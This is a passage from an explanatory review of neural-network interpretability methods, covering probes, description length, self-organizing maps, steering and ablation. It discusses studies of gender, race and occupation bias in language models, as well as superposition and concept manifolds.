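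Shuffling labels within groups is useful when the labels are correlated with another variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation vector from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Copies from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position, which preserves the effect of position and removes any other link between vectors and labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, with an average lead in AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

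For French painters, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels separately among painters with and without work in a museum. In the earlier example, a probe trained on these shuffled labels could reach 70% through museum status alone. If a probe trained on the real labels scored 85%, the extra 15 points would be evidence of something more specific to French painters.

### Description-length probing

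Voita and Titov measure how much effort it takes to learn the labels. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They can use a probe to compress the message. The cost of sending one label is

bits = −log₂(probability that the probe gives the correct label)

A label with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit to send, and one with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits. Alice sends the first few labels without a probe. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on these labels, use it to compress the next batch, retrain it on everything sent so far, and repeat these steps until Bob has all the labels.

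Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and a probe can only guess, at 1 bit per label, until it learns to give the correct answers a probability of 0.9. Each label then takes about 0.152 bits. If the probe needs 100 examples to learn this, the total code length is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If it needs 500, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first has a shorter code length because it learns the pattern from fewer examples.

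Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before the model processes any context.

| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
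| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels take many more bits to send. Layers 1 and 2 have almost the same accuracy, but their description lengths differ by about 20%. Voita and Titov report that description lengths were stable across random seeds and ten different probe designs.

By this measure, the first layer represents parts of speech best, but selectivity is higher in the second. The measures disagree because selectivity rises when individual words are harder to recognise, as they are in the second layer. Description length depends only on how easily the probe learns the real labels, even if it does so partly by recognising words. The first layer is the better choice for reading parts of speech from the network, though the second may be better for studying what the network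 has learned beyond the identity of each word.

With rare concepts, the comparison has to account for the class sizes. Labeling each of 23,800 painters "French" or "not French" at 1 bit per label takes 23,800 bits. Knowing that only 151 of them are French reduces this to about 1,300 bits, without using any activations. A probe therefore shows something about the layer only if it needs fewer bits than that.

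Description length has been useful in work on bias, such as *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021). *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) also includes it.

### Sparse probing

An ordinary linear probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its score doesn't show whether the concept depends on a few neurons or thousands. Gurnee and colleagues limit the probe to k neurons and try different values of k. One of their methods for choosing the neurons trains a probe on a larger set, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, and repeats this with the remaining neurons until there are k left.

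Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 concepts on seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the data came from passages that mention people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The labels included the person's sex and six occupations (actor, athlete, journalist, politician, researcher and singer). They found individual neurons that coded for a person's gender. The larger models tended to represent facts about people with fewer neurons.

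However, switching off single neurons of this kind had very little effect on how well the models classified people's gender or occupation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the models may have computed this information in an earlier layer, or that other neurons carry it too. A sparse probe can easily miss such duplicates, because once it has one good neuron, a second that responds the same way adds nothing to its score.

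If a probe does poorly with one neuron and well with several, the concept may be distributed over neurons that each respond to many unrelated things, or it may be a combination of simpler concepts. For instance, a probe for living female footballers might need one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football.

The names given to such neurons also need checking. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to athletes in particular sports, but most responded to the sport in general, and the one thought to represent ice hockey seemed to respond to Canada.

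### Running a probe and a map on the same layer

One way to use a self-organizing map and a probe together is:

1. Use the same activation vectors and labels for both.
2. Train the map on all the examples, without labels, and calculate the concept's relative entropy.
3. Train a linear probe on four fifths of the examples and test it on the rest. Repeat this until every example has been in a test set once, then calculate the AUC.
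4. Shuffle the concept labels separately within each target class and calculate both scores again. Do this at least a few hundred times, retraining the probe each time.
5. Count a result as positive if the real score is higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. Use a stricter threshold if there are many concepts or layers.

It also helps to turn the map into a predictor, because the AUC of its predictions can be compared directly with the probe's. For each test painter, the prediction is the fraction of training painters in the same cell to whom the concept applies.

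| Map | Probe | Likely interpretation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The concept's examples gather in part of the space, and a linear probe can read the concept | Whether the network uses it |
| Negative | Positive | The concept is readable but isn't one of the main ways the examples differ | Whether the probe does better than on an untrained network |
| Positive | Negative | The concept has a shape that a flat boundary misses, the probe had too few examples, or the map result is due to chance | The map's own predictions and a concept activation region |
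| Negative | Negative | Neither method found the concept | Whether they could have detected it |

In the second case, a map would be the wrong tool for auditing bias, because it could miss information that later layers can easily extract.

In the third case, if the map's predictions for new painters are better than chance, the concentration is real. A concept activation region may then succeed where the flat boundary failed, as with tigers and zebras, or the probe may have too many weights for the number of examples, which is likely for a group of 30 painters in a layer with hundreds of neurons. If the map's predictions are no better than chance, its high relative entropy was probably an accident.

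Two negative results don't prove that the concept is absent. To measure how strong a signal each method needs, one can choose a random group of the same size as the concept and add a fixed vector to its members' activations, starting small and repeating with larger vectors. If a group of 30 painters has to move by more than the typical distance between two painters before either method detects the shift, the negative results are very weak evidence of absence. Even if the methods are sensitive, the concept could have been present in the individual word vectors and lost when they were averaged.

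## Testing whether a language model uses gender, race or occupation

A probe or a map can show that a layer carries a concept, but testing whether the model uses it takes an intervention.

Most of the information in a language model's activations is irrelevant to predicting any single token. If a user mentions that she is a nurse and then asks for the capital of France, her gender and job may well remain in the activations because either could matter later in the conversation, but neither should affect the answer "Paris". In a layer with two neurons, the next layer might compute 3 × the first + 0 × the second. If the second neuron is 1 for women and 0 for men, a probe can read gender from it perfectly, but changing that neuron has no effect on the result.

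The same information could still matter in a different task, such as deciding whom to hire. So anyone who claims that a model uses gender has to specify which outputs gender affects.

### Three ways to change an activation vector

Suppose a layer's activation vector for one input is h = (5, 0), and the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8) represents gender.

| Intervention | Calculation | New vector |
|---|---|---|
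| Removing the direction | h − (h · u)u | (3.2, −2.4) |
| Switching off a feature that points along u and has an activation of 2 | h − 2u | (3.8, −1.6) |
| Adding the vector with a strength of 4 | h + 4u | (7.4, 3.2) |

Removing a direction subtracts the part of the vector along it, which here is h · u = 3. Every input then has the value 0 along u, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell men from women. They may still be able to use another direction that carries the same information.

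Switching off a sparse autoencoder feature subtracts its contribution to the vector. Inputs for which the feature was inactive don't change at all.

Adding a vector to the activations, also called steering, shifts them by the same amount for every input. Researchers often calculate the vector by averaging the activations for texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it.

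### What a change in the output shows

If removing a direction changes the output, the later layers probably depended on something in it. Adding a vector gives weaker evidence, because a changed output shows only that the later layers can respond to that direction, and the added vector may be much larger than any difference between real inputs. An intervention can also work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) note in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, citing earlier research.

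A lack of change is also ambiguous, because the model may have a second copy of the information, or the intervention may have had two effects that cancelled each other out.

Large changes to the activations can disrupt a model whatever they represent, so these experiments need controls:

- **Random directions of equal size.** If adding a gender vector changes 30% of the answers and random vectors of the same length change 25%, the effect has little to do with gender. For features, the equivalent is to switch off equally many random ones with similar activations.
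- **Unrelated abilities.** The model should still write coherently and do other tasks as well as before. Otherwise a drop in biased answers may just be part of a general decline.
- **Related concepts.** A lawyer vector should make answers more typical of a lawyer, and not equally typical of every profession.

A small step in almost any direction has some effect on the model's output, and a step the opposite way has roughly the opposite effect. So if adding a vector raises the chance of a "yes" and subtracting it lowers the chance, that isn't enough to show that the model uses the concept.

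### Can a model lose its stereotypes and still recognise race?

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether they could reduce a model's demographic bias without harming its ability to recognise demographics. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. Each prompt listed eight words and asked the model to label every word Black, White, Asian or Hispanic.

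Some prompts listed first names from a dataset with known labels, and the model matched those labels 94.9% of the time. Other prompts listed jobs, such as "janitor" and "engineer". A job title is no good reason to choose one race over another, so a consistent choice reveals a stereotype. Shan and Mueller measured this bias as the relative entropy of the model's labels for each job with respect to an even split. Scores range from 0, when the labels are evenly divided, to 2 bits, when a job always gets the same race, and the average was 0.910. Shan and Mueller don't name the unit, but their normalised scores imply bits.

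They then selected 100 sparse autoencoder features per layer in two ways. With attribution, they estimated how much each feature affects the probability of the model's answer. With correlation, they looked for features whose activity rises or falls with a demographic label. They switched off the selected features at the last token of each name or job.

| Race features switched off | Names labelled correctly | Bias for jobs (bits) |
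|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Selected on names, by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Selected on names, by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Selected on names, by both methods | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Selected on jobs, by attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Selected on jobs, by correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |

Attribution on names cut race bias by 34.2% and lowered recognition by two percentage points. For gender, the same method cut bias by 6.1%, and recognition rose from 87.3% to 88.0%. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on separate mechanisms.

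The results support at least a partial separation, but the paper doesn't report the effect of switching off random features. The effects on race bias range from a 34% decrease to a 96% increase, so without that comparison we don't know how unusual a 34% decrease is.

A second test used Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the stereotype for the job. Switching off the gender features selected by attribution raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the other 480 stayed at about 82 to 83%, which suggests that the intervention affected stereotypes in particular. But the other ways of selecting features raised accuracy on the 240 sentences to between 78.3% and 78.9%. The selection method made little difference, so random features might do nearly as well.

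A damaged model can also appear fair on the bias measure, because choosing labels at random would give a score close to 0. Name recognition is a partial check on this, but a model could still recognise names while its answers about jobs got worse. In the race and profession category, only 73.6% of labels were valid on average across the selection methods, and the analysis excludes the invalid ones.

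The separation also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Shan and Mueller asked for the label before the word, as in "Asian – Ming", every race intervention reduced recognition and increased bias. So they didn't find stereotype features that one could simply delete from the model.

The pattern was different again for education, where the model had to choose the level of education for each job and Shan and Mueller compared its answers with US employment statistics. Switching off the features selected by attribution increased the bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost every job. For teachers, the share of "Bachelor" answers rose from 75% to 100%. Switching off the features selected by correlation reduced the bias by 30.7%, but some answers look less sensible. For lawyers, the share of "Doctoral" answers fell from 100% to 43%, with the rest divided between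 "Bachelor" and "Master".

The names given to the features may also be misleading. The five highest-attribution features that Shan and Mueller describe respond to dates and numbers, programming code and scientific language. The researchers interpret these features as signs of formal writing, which they say the model associates with competence and, through competence, with race or gender. But the prompts asked for a strictly formatted list, and features for code and numbers might just help the model produce one. Running the same interventions on a list task without demographic labels would help distinguish the two explanations.

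### Does a user's background change how competent the model assumes they are?

A model can give similar answers to men and women even if its activations differ between them. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such differences in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

They wrote sentences in which a user claims to be an expert or a beginner. To get an expertise vector, they subtracted the average activation vector for the beginner sentences from the average for the expert sentences. A prompt's expertise score is how far its last activation vector extends in that direction, calculated as h · u, as before.

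They then collected 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations and added a short description of the user, such as "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer". They also measured the reading level of the answers with two formulas based on word length, word familiarity and sentence length. Each group's average comes from 10,000 answers.

The expertise score was higher for adults than for children, and generally higher when the user's job matched the question. But it also varied with race and income, which should not affect it. Gemma-2-2B had higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Stating a relevant job generally reduced these differences.

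The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, though it did differ between high-income and low-income users. Fuentes and Mueller describe the race and gender differences as latent biases, which tests of the output would miss. But reading level is only one property of an answer. If the model gave women equally complex but more cautious advice, this measure wouldn't detect it.

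"Locating concepts in neural network layers with self-organizing maps" tested whether the expertise vector affects behaviour by adding and subtracting it in a middle layer (layer 10 in Gemma-2-2B, 20 in Gemma-2-9B and 13 in Llama-3-8B). In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, adding the vector raised the reading level and subtracting the vector lowered it. The paper also applied the vector while the model decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job, using 111 résumés with names that suggested different races and genders.

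| Model | Hired, vector subtracted | Hired, no change | Hired, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering with the vector can change hiring decisions, but this doesn't establish that the models normally base those decisions on expertise. Subtracting the vector cut Llama's hiring rate by more than half, yet without steering, the candidates Llama rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

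Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork, but their own figures support this only modestly. Subtracting a collaboration vector lowered the hiring rate to 85.4%, and subtracting an adaptability vector lowered it to 88.5%. Both effects were much smaller than that of subtracting the expertise vector.

The size of the intervention may explain part of this. In the question task, Fuentes and Mueller added five times the expertise vector, which is the average difference between their expert and beginner sentences. For Gemma-2-9B, they subtracted ten times the vector. If they used similar strengths for hiring, they changed the activations far more than a name on a résumé would. They report no comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would check whether any change of that size has a similar effect.

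Without steering, race and gender made no significant difference to hiring rates. According to the main text, the expertise signals still differed between groups in this task, but the appendix reports no significant differences in those scores. The evidence for latent bias therefore comes mainly from the work questions.

A more direct test would connect the two parts of the study by taking the activations for "I'm a woman" on each question and changing only their expertise score to the value for "I'm a man". If the answer then became more like the one given to the man, the difference in expertise scores would explain at least some of the difference in treatment. This test would also keep the intervention at a realistic size.

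### Adding an occupation to the model itself

Companies often assign a language model a role through a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues compared this with adding a role directly to the model's activations. They tested six roles, including a mergers lawyer, a law professor, a cashier and an athlete, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

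For each role, the researchers gave the model 90 questions, 15 from the role's own field and 75 from the other roles' fields. They subtracted the model's activations on each question without a role from its activations with the role, then averaged the differences into a vector for that role, giving both kinds of questions equal weight. Because the model answered the same questions in every role, the lawyer vector should contain more than the vocabulary of legal questions.

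The vectors were very consistent. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues repeated the extraction 30 times per role, and every vector was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's. Even the vectors for the mergers lawyer and the law professor were 49 to 53 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 degrees apart in Llama.

They then added the vectors in layers 19 to 21 of Qwen and layer 12 of Llama while the models wrote their answers. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the answers and counted each one as a success if it was coherent and fully expressed the role. The table gives the change in success rate for each model, at the output randomness setting where steering worked best.

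| What they added | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Role vector | +22.8 points | +7.0 points |
| Random vector of the same size | +2.4 points | −0.9 points |

The changes from the random vectors were too small to distinguish from zero. In Qwen, the role vector raised the success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%. To check that it added the intended role and not just a more professional tone, the researchers also scored every answer against the other five roles. The gain for the intended role was 24.7 points higher than the average change for the others.

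These controls make the Qwen study the strongest of the three intervention studies. It shows that the later layers respond to this particular direction and that the response matches the role. It doesn't show that a role prompt works through the same direction. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues scaled the added vector to 0.3 times the length of a typical activation vector. They report that the natural difference between activations with and without a role is about 0.1 times that length, so the added vector was about three times its natural size.

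One could test whether the prompt works through the role's direction by keeping the prompt and removing that direction. If the model stopped acting like a lawyer, but kept doing so when random directions were removed instead, the prompt's effect would depend on the role's direction.

Another limitation is that all the scores came from a single judge, GPT-4.1-mini. A human reader agreed with it on 38 of 49 pairs of Qwen's answers. The reader was one of the researchers but didn't know which condition each answer came from.

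In Llama, the vectors identified the roles just as reliably but hardly changed the answers. The 7-point gain appeared only when the model always chose its most likely next token. In a broader search over layers and steering strengths, none of the 103 combinations tried in Llama raised the average role score above its level without steering, compared with 37 of 70 in Qwen.

As a check, the researchers tried a vector for answering in French. It produced coherent French in 76.7% of Qwen's answers at the best strength, but in none of Llama's. So the method works in Qwen, and its failure in Llama isn't specific to occupations. The researchers say the problem may lie in their own set-up, because others have steered the same Llama model with vectors calculated differently.

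The role vectors also had a large part in common. The average of the six vectors gives a shared direction, which accounted for about 70% of the squared length of Llama's vectors on average. In Qwen, its share ranged from 36% to 76%, depending on the role. One might expect the largest part of a vector to have the largest effect, so the researchers added the two parts to Qwen separately:

| Part of the vector | Change in success rate |
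|---|---|
| Whole vector | +22.8 points |
| Part specific to the role | +16.9 points |
| Shared part | +4.4 points |
| Random vector | +2.4 points |

Adding the shared part had little effect, even though the vector added was on average about 14% longer than the one for the specific part. The shared part may represent having any assigned role, but the researchers don't claim to have identified it. A map or cluster analysis of these activations could easily pick up the shared direction first, because it accounts for much of the variation between answers with and without a role, even though the smaller differences between roles have more effect on which role the model expresses.

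### Why different active neurons aren't enough

A simpler kind of study leaves the model unchanged and compares which neurons are active with and without a demographic description. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) did this with five models in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*. They asked the models how a person with certain characteristics would rate a text, for example for toxicity or politeness, and compared the answers with ratings from people who had those characteristics.

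For each answer, they listed the ten most active neurons in every layer. They then calculated what share of these neurons were missing from the list when the prompt gave no demographic details. Suppose a layer's lists had only five neurons each, with A, B, C, D and E when the prompt included the details and A, B, C, F and G when it didn't. D and E appear only with the details, so the share is 2 / 5, or 40%.

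If these neurons helped the model adopt a person's perspective, demographic details that activated more new neurons might also bring its ratings closer to that group's. The results were mixed. For toxicity, the correlation between the share of new neurons and agreement with people was 0.74 in Llama and 0.77 in Qwen. For sentiment in Gemma it was −0.89, so agreement tended to be worse when more new neurons were activated. DeepSeek's model activated the most new neurons, but no single demographic detail improved its agreement.

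Each correlation is also based on only five to nine demographic characteristics. With the eight used for toxicity, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and the study calculated 25 correlations.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the new neurons caused the change in ratings. The two prompts contain different words, so some different neurons will be active whatever those words mean. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also recorded the neurons while the model was writing its answer. If the demographic detail changes the answer from "slightly toxic" to "very toxic", different neurons may be active because the model is writing different words, in which case the new answer caused the change in neurons.

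The list can exaggerate small differences, because a neuron that drops from tenth to eleventh place disappears from it even if its activation has barely changed. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as "a person with a blue car", would show how many neurons change with any addition to the prompt.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not intervene on the neurons. One way to do so would be to keep the demographic details in the prompt but set the new neurons to their values from the run without those details. If the rating returned to its original value, and resetting the same number of other neurons had less effect, that would be good evidence that the new neurons carried the details' influence on the rating.

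### The best layer to read and the best layer to change

The intervention studies located the attributes in different places, partly because they searched in different ways.

| Study and model | Layers where the concept is clearest | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, Qwen | 22 to 24 | 19 to 21 |
| Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, Llama | 23 to 27 | 12 |
| Fuentes and Mueller, three models | Not compared | 10, 20 and 13 |
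| Shan and Mueller, Gemma-2-9B | Not compared | Every other layer |

Fuentes and Mueller chose middle layers because earlier research had found them suitable for steering, while Shan and Mueller intervened throughout the network. In most layers, the top 100 features accounted for 75 to 85% of the total attribution, compared with about 30% in the first layer. This suggests that the effect was spread across layers but concentrated in relatively few features within most of them.

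Only the role study allows a comparison between the layers where a concept can be read and the layers where it can be changed. In both models, the roles were furthest apart in layers later than those the researchers chose for steering. A plausible reason is that a later layer contains more information about the role but leaves fewer layers after it for a change to affect the model's words.

The evidence for this is weak, though. On the questions used to choose the layers, steering Qwen in layers 19 to 21 worked 6.1 points better than in the layers selected when extracting the vectors, with an uncertainty range from 1.1 points worse to 13.3 points better. Steering worked so poorly in Llama that the choice of layer 12 is little evidence of where roles are easiest to change.

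Huang and Chang's shape-counting network is a clearer example because copying activations worked in the middle layers, but probes predicted the count best from the final layers.

Researchers have had a similar debate about facts stored in language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used interventions to trace factual recall mainly to the middle layers, then changed individual facts by editing weights there. A year later, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that the tracing results gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit, and that edits could succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

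According to Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, Braun and colleagues (2025) found that consistent, well-separated directions steer better, while Bas and Novak (2025) found that separation doesn't predict success. Llama's role vectors were consistent and well separated but barely steered the model, so those properties aren't enough to make steering work.

Someone who wants to change a concept should therefore test the intervention itself in several layers and measure the final effect on examples that were not used to choose the layer. For an audit that only needs to detect the concept, the layer with the best probe score on new examples is still the sensible choice.

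## What the methods show about distributed representation

Two methods can give opposite answers about the same layer and both be right, because each can find only certain forms of representation.

| Method | Form of representation it can find |
|---|---|
| Inspecting single neurons | One neuron for each concept |
| Maps and clusters | Groups of similar activation vectors, each close to a prototype |
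| Linear probes | One direction for each concept |
| Sparse autoencoders | Many directions, only a few of them active for any one input |

A distributed representation can take any of the last three forms, so a negative result may only mean that the concept takes a form the method cannot detect.

### A direction that a map can miss

Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and the data contain equal numbers of women and men. Along one direction in activation space, the women's vectors average 1 and the men's average −1. In every direction, individual vectors vary around their group's average with noise of standard deviation 1.

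The best linear probe measures only a vector's position along that one direction and labels the vector "woman" if that position is above 0. It mislabels a vector that lies more than one standard deviation from its own group's average, toward the other group's average. This happens 16% of the time, so the probe's accuracy is 84%.

The direction doesn't have to line up with a single neuron. If all 512 neurons contribute to it equally, each neuron's average differs between women and men by only 2 / √512, or 0.09. The best guess from any one neuron would be right about 52% of the time, but the probe reaches 84% by adding up the signals from all 512.

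A map compares whole vectors instead. The expected squared distance between two women is 2 × 512 = 1,024, because both vectors contribute a variance of 1 in each dimension. It rises to 1,028 between a woman and a man, because the difference between the group averages adds 2² = 4. Individual squared distances typically vary by about 64, so the extra 4 is almost undetectable. A randomly chosen woman is closer to another random woman than to a random man only about 52% of the time. Cosine distance, which d'Aquin used, doesn't help. It averages about 0.998 within a group and 1.002 across groups, and typically varies by 0.044.

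A map of this layer may therefore show no sign of gender. With thousands of examples, though, it might well arrange itself along gender, because each prototype is roughly an average of many examples, and averaging reduces the noise. The vectors in this case also happen to vary most along the gender direction, where the variance is 2 (1 from the noise and 1 from the difference between the groups), compared with 1 in every other direction.

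Real layers are unlikely to be this simple. Suppose the length of the biography, the painter's period and eight other properties unrelated to gender each have their own direction with a variance of 25. The best probe is still 84% accurate, but these ten properties vary much more than gender and so have more influence on the map. In a map with two cells, the relative entropy for women would be 0.26 nats if the cells divided the painters by gender as well as possible, and 0 if they divided them by biography length.

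The probe also needs unlimited labelled examples to reach 84%. A simple probe whose direction is the difference between the two groups' averages would reach about 83% with 5,000 examples, 76% with 512 and 66% with 100.

### Clusters that a linear probe can miss

Conversely, a map can separate a concept that a linear probe can't. Suppose a layer arranges painters in six tight clusters of equal size at the corners of a regular hexagon, and every second cluster consists of court painters. A map with one cell per cluster would have three cells full of court painters and three with none. The relative entropy would be 0.69 nats, the maximum for a concept that covers half the data. As with the tigers and zebras, no straight line can separate the two kinds of painter. The best line puts four of the six clusters on the correct side, so a linear probe's accuracy can't exceed 67%.

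The probe fails only because the clusters all lie in one plane. A layer with hundreds of neurons often has room for each cluster to have its own direction, and a flat boundary could then separate them perfectly. But even a successful probe gives only one score for "court painter", so it wouldn't show that the layer contains three separate groups of court painters.

### One cell for a painter who is several things at once

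A painter who is female, French and a realist belongs to three of d'Aquin's concepts but has only one best-matching cell, so she adds to the count at that cell in all three concept maps.

Suppose being French adds 6 to the first neuron's activation, being a realist adds 3 to the second's, and being female adds 1 to the third's. Half the painters have each property, and the properties are unrelated, so there are eight types of painter. The table shows how a map would divide them if it kept its prototypes as close to the examples as possible.

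| Cells | Division | French | Realist | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | French or not | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | French or not, realist or not | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 8 | One cell for each type | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last three columns give the relative entropy in nats. Women score 0 on the smaller maps, although the third neuron identifies them perfectly.

Each further property of this kind doubles the number of cells needed. Eight properties need 256 cells, more than the 225 on d'Aquin's grid. Twenty would need over a million cells, but only twenty directions. A biography has many more than eight properties, so a map has to leave out most of the ones a layer might represent.

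Recording the distance to every prototype preserves much more information than recording only which one is closest. With three neurons, the distances to four prototypes that don't all lie in one plane determine a vector's exact position. D'Aquin and Klochko used graded distances when they compared map cells with sparse autoencoder features in the materials network MEGNet, so their good results for map cells don't show that a single best-matching cell is enough.

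Another option is to describe each input as a combination of features. The female French realist has the activation vector (6, 3, 1), which is 6 × French + 3 × realist + 1 × female. The same three features can describe the other seven types. The features that sparse autoencoders find rarely correspond to concepts so neatly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in a real language model, one concept normally involves several features and one feature normally responds to several concepts. Combinations of features matched concepts better than single features did, but each feature still didn't have a unique meaning. The study covered one type of sparse autoencoder and a task about words.

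### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles. It can still represent three features if their directions overlap, which is the simplest case of superposition. For example, the directions could be 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- Realist: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Female: (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, we multiply the vector by that feature's direction, number by number, and add up the products. We then set the total to 0 if it is negative.

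| Features present | Activation vector | Readings for French, realist, female | After replacing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and realist | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings of −0.5 in the first row are interference from the overlap. Replacing negatives with 0 removes it when only one feature is present. When two are present, the method identifies both, but at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the vector is the same as for a painter with none. No probe, map or sparse autoencoder could tell these two painters apart using this layer alone.

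Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each of the three features appears independently in 5% of inputs, then 95% of the inputs that contain any of them contain only one. That share falls to 43% if each feature appears in half the inputs.

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks can learn such arrangements in training. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes their model, which has to pass M features through N neurons, where M is larger than N, and then reconstruct them:

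x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here f lists the features, the columns of W are their directions, and x is the activation vector. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b is a list of adjustable constants. The sparser the features are, the more of them the trained model represents with the same neurons. One measure of this is the sum of the squared weights in W divided by the number of neurons. In the example, there are two neurons and three directions, each with a length of 1, so the result is 3 / 2, or 1.5 features per neuron.

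A layer can hold only a limited number of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, explains that suppressing interference also shrinks the true values, as in the second row of the table. If the readout is purely linear and has to work for every combination of features, the number of neurons needed grows almost with the square of the number of features present at once. For some families of tasks, computing the answers takes more neurons than storing them.

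Superposition affects self-organizing maps and linear probes differently. In the two-neuron layer, the first neuron is active for French painters, but less so if the painter is a realist or a woman. A map would show three clear groups if most painters had just one of these three features. A linear probe for French painters would be wrong only for painters with all three.

### Evidence that features are directions

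If features are directions that add up, the activation vector for a picture of two things should be close to the sum of the vectors for each thing alone. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) tested this on a vision transformer with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the first two vectors resembled the third. The same was true of photographs of a dog, a cat, and the pair. Over ten further examples, the resemblance was significantly stronger than a baseline calculated from the two separate pictures. The raw pixels showed no such effect.

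This supports the idea that vectors combine simply, but Klindt and colleagues measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which ignores length. The average of two vectors has the same direction as their sum, so a network that averaged the information from different parts of a picture would pass the test too.

Klindt and colleagues also argue theoretically that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify its inputs has to represent the properties behind the data linearly. One assumption is that all these properties matter for the task, so the argument may not cover gender in a network that predicts museum presence, where the representation of gender could be a side effect of training.

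Other evidence comes from testing whether features make sense to people. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Faruqui and colleagues in which people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. They succeeded 57% of the time with groups from ordinary word vectors and 71% of the time with groups from sparse versions of the same vectors. In a similar test in 2012, Murphy and colleagues found an increase from 46% to 92%. These results show that people find sparse features easier to understand, but not that a network computes with them. The oldest study in the overview is from 1989, when Ritter and Kohonen used a self-organizing map to find groups of related words.

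### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts have an order that doesn't fit along a single direction. Suppose a layer places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, and we measure their positions along the direction from the center to Monday. Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday are at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday are at −0.90. We need a second direction to tell the days in each pair apart.

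In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found shapes like this in layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The days of the week formed a cycle. Colours, ages and temperatures also lay on smooth curves or surfaces, with similar values close together. The researchers used sentence templates in which little changed except the concept. In ordinary text, the many other differences between sentences could easily hide the cycle of days. A self-organizing map might therefore show the days as a ring of cells for the templates but show no trace of them for a collection of news articles.

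They then moved activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's answers changed smoothly. This shows that the positions affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the whole curve, because small changes in activations usually produce small changes in output. A stronger test would move the activations from Monday to Thursday both along the curve and in a straight line. If only the route along the curve made "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday" the most likely answer on the way, that would show that the shape itself matters.

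Bhalla and colleagues also trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the same layer. None achieved the ideal of reproducing a whole curve with a small, fixed group of features, no more than the curve has dimensions. They needed many more features, each covering part of the curve and overlapping with others. On the curve for years, some features followed the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others followed the decade.

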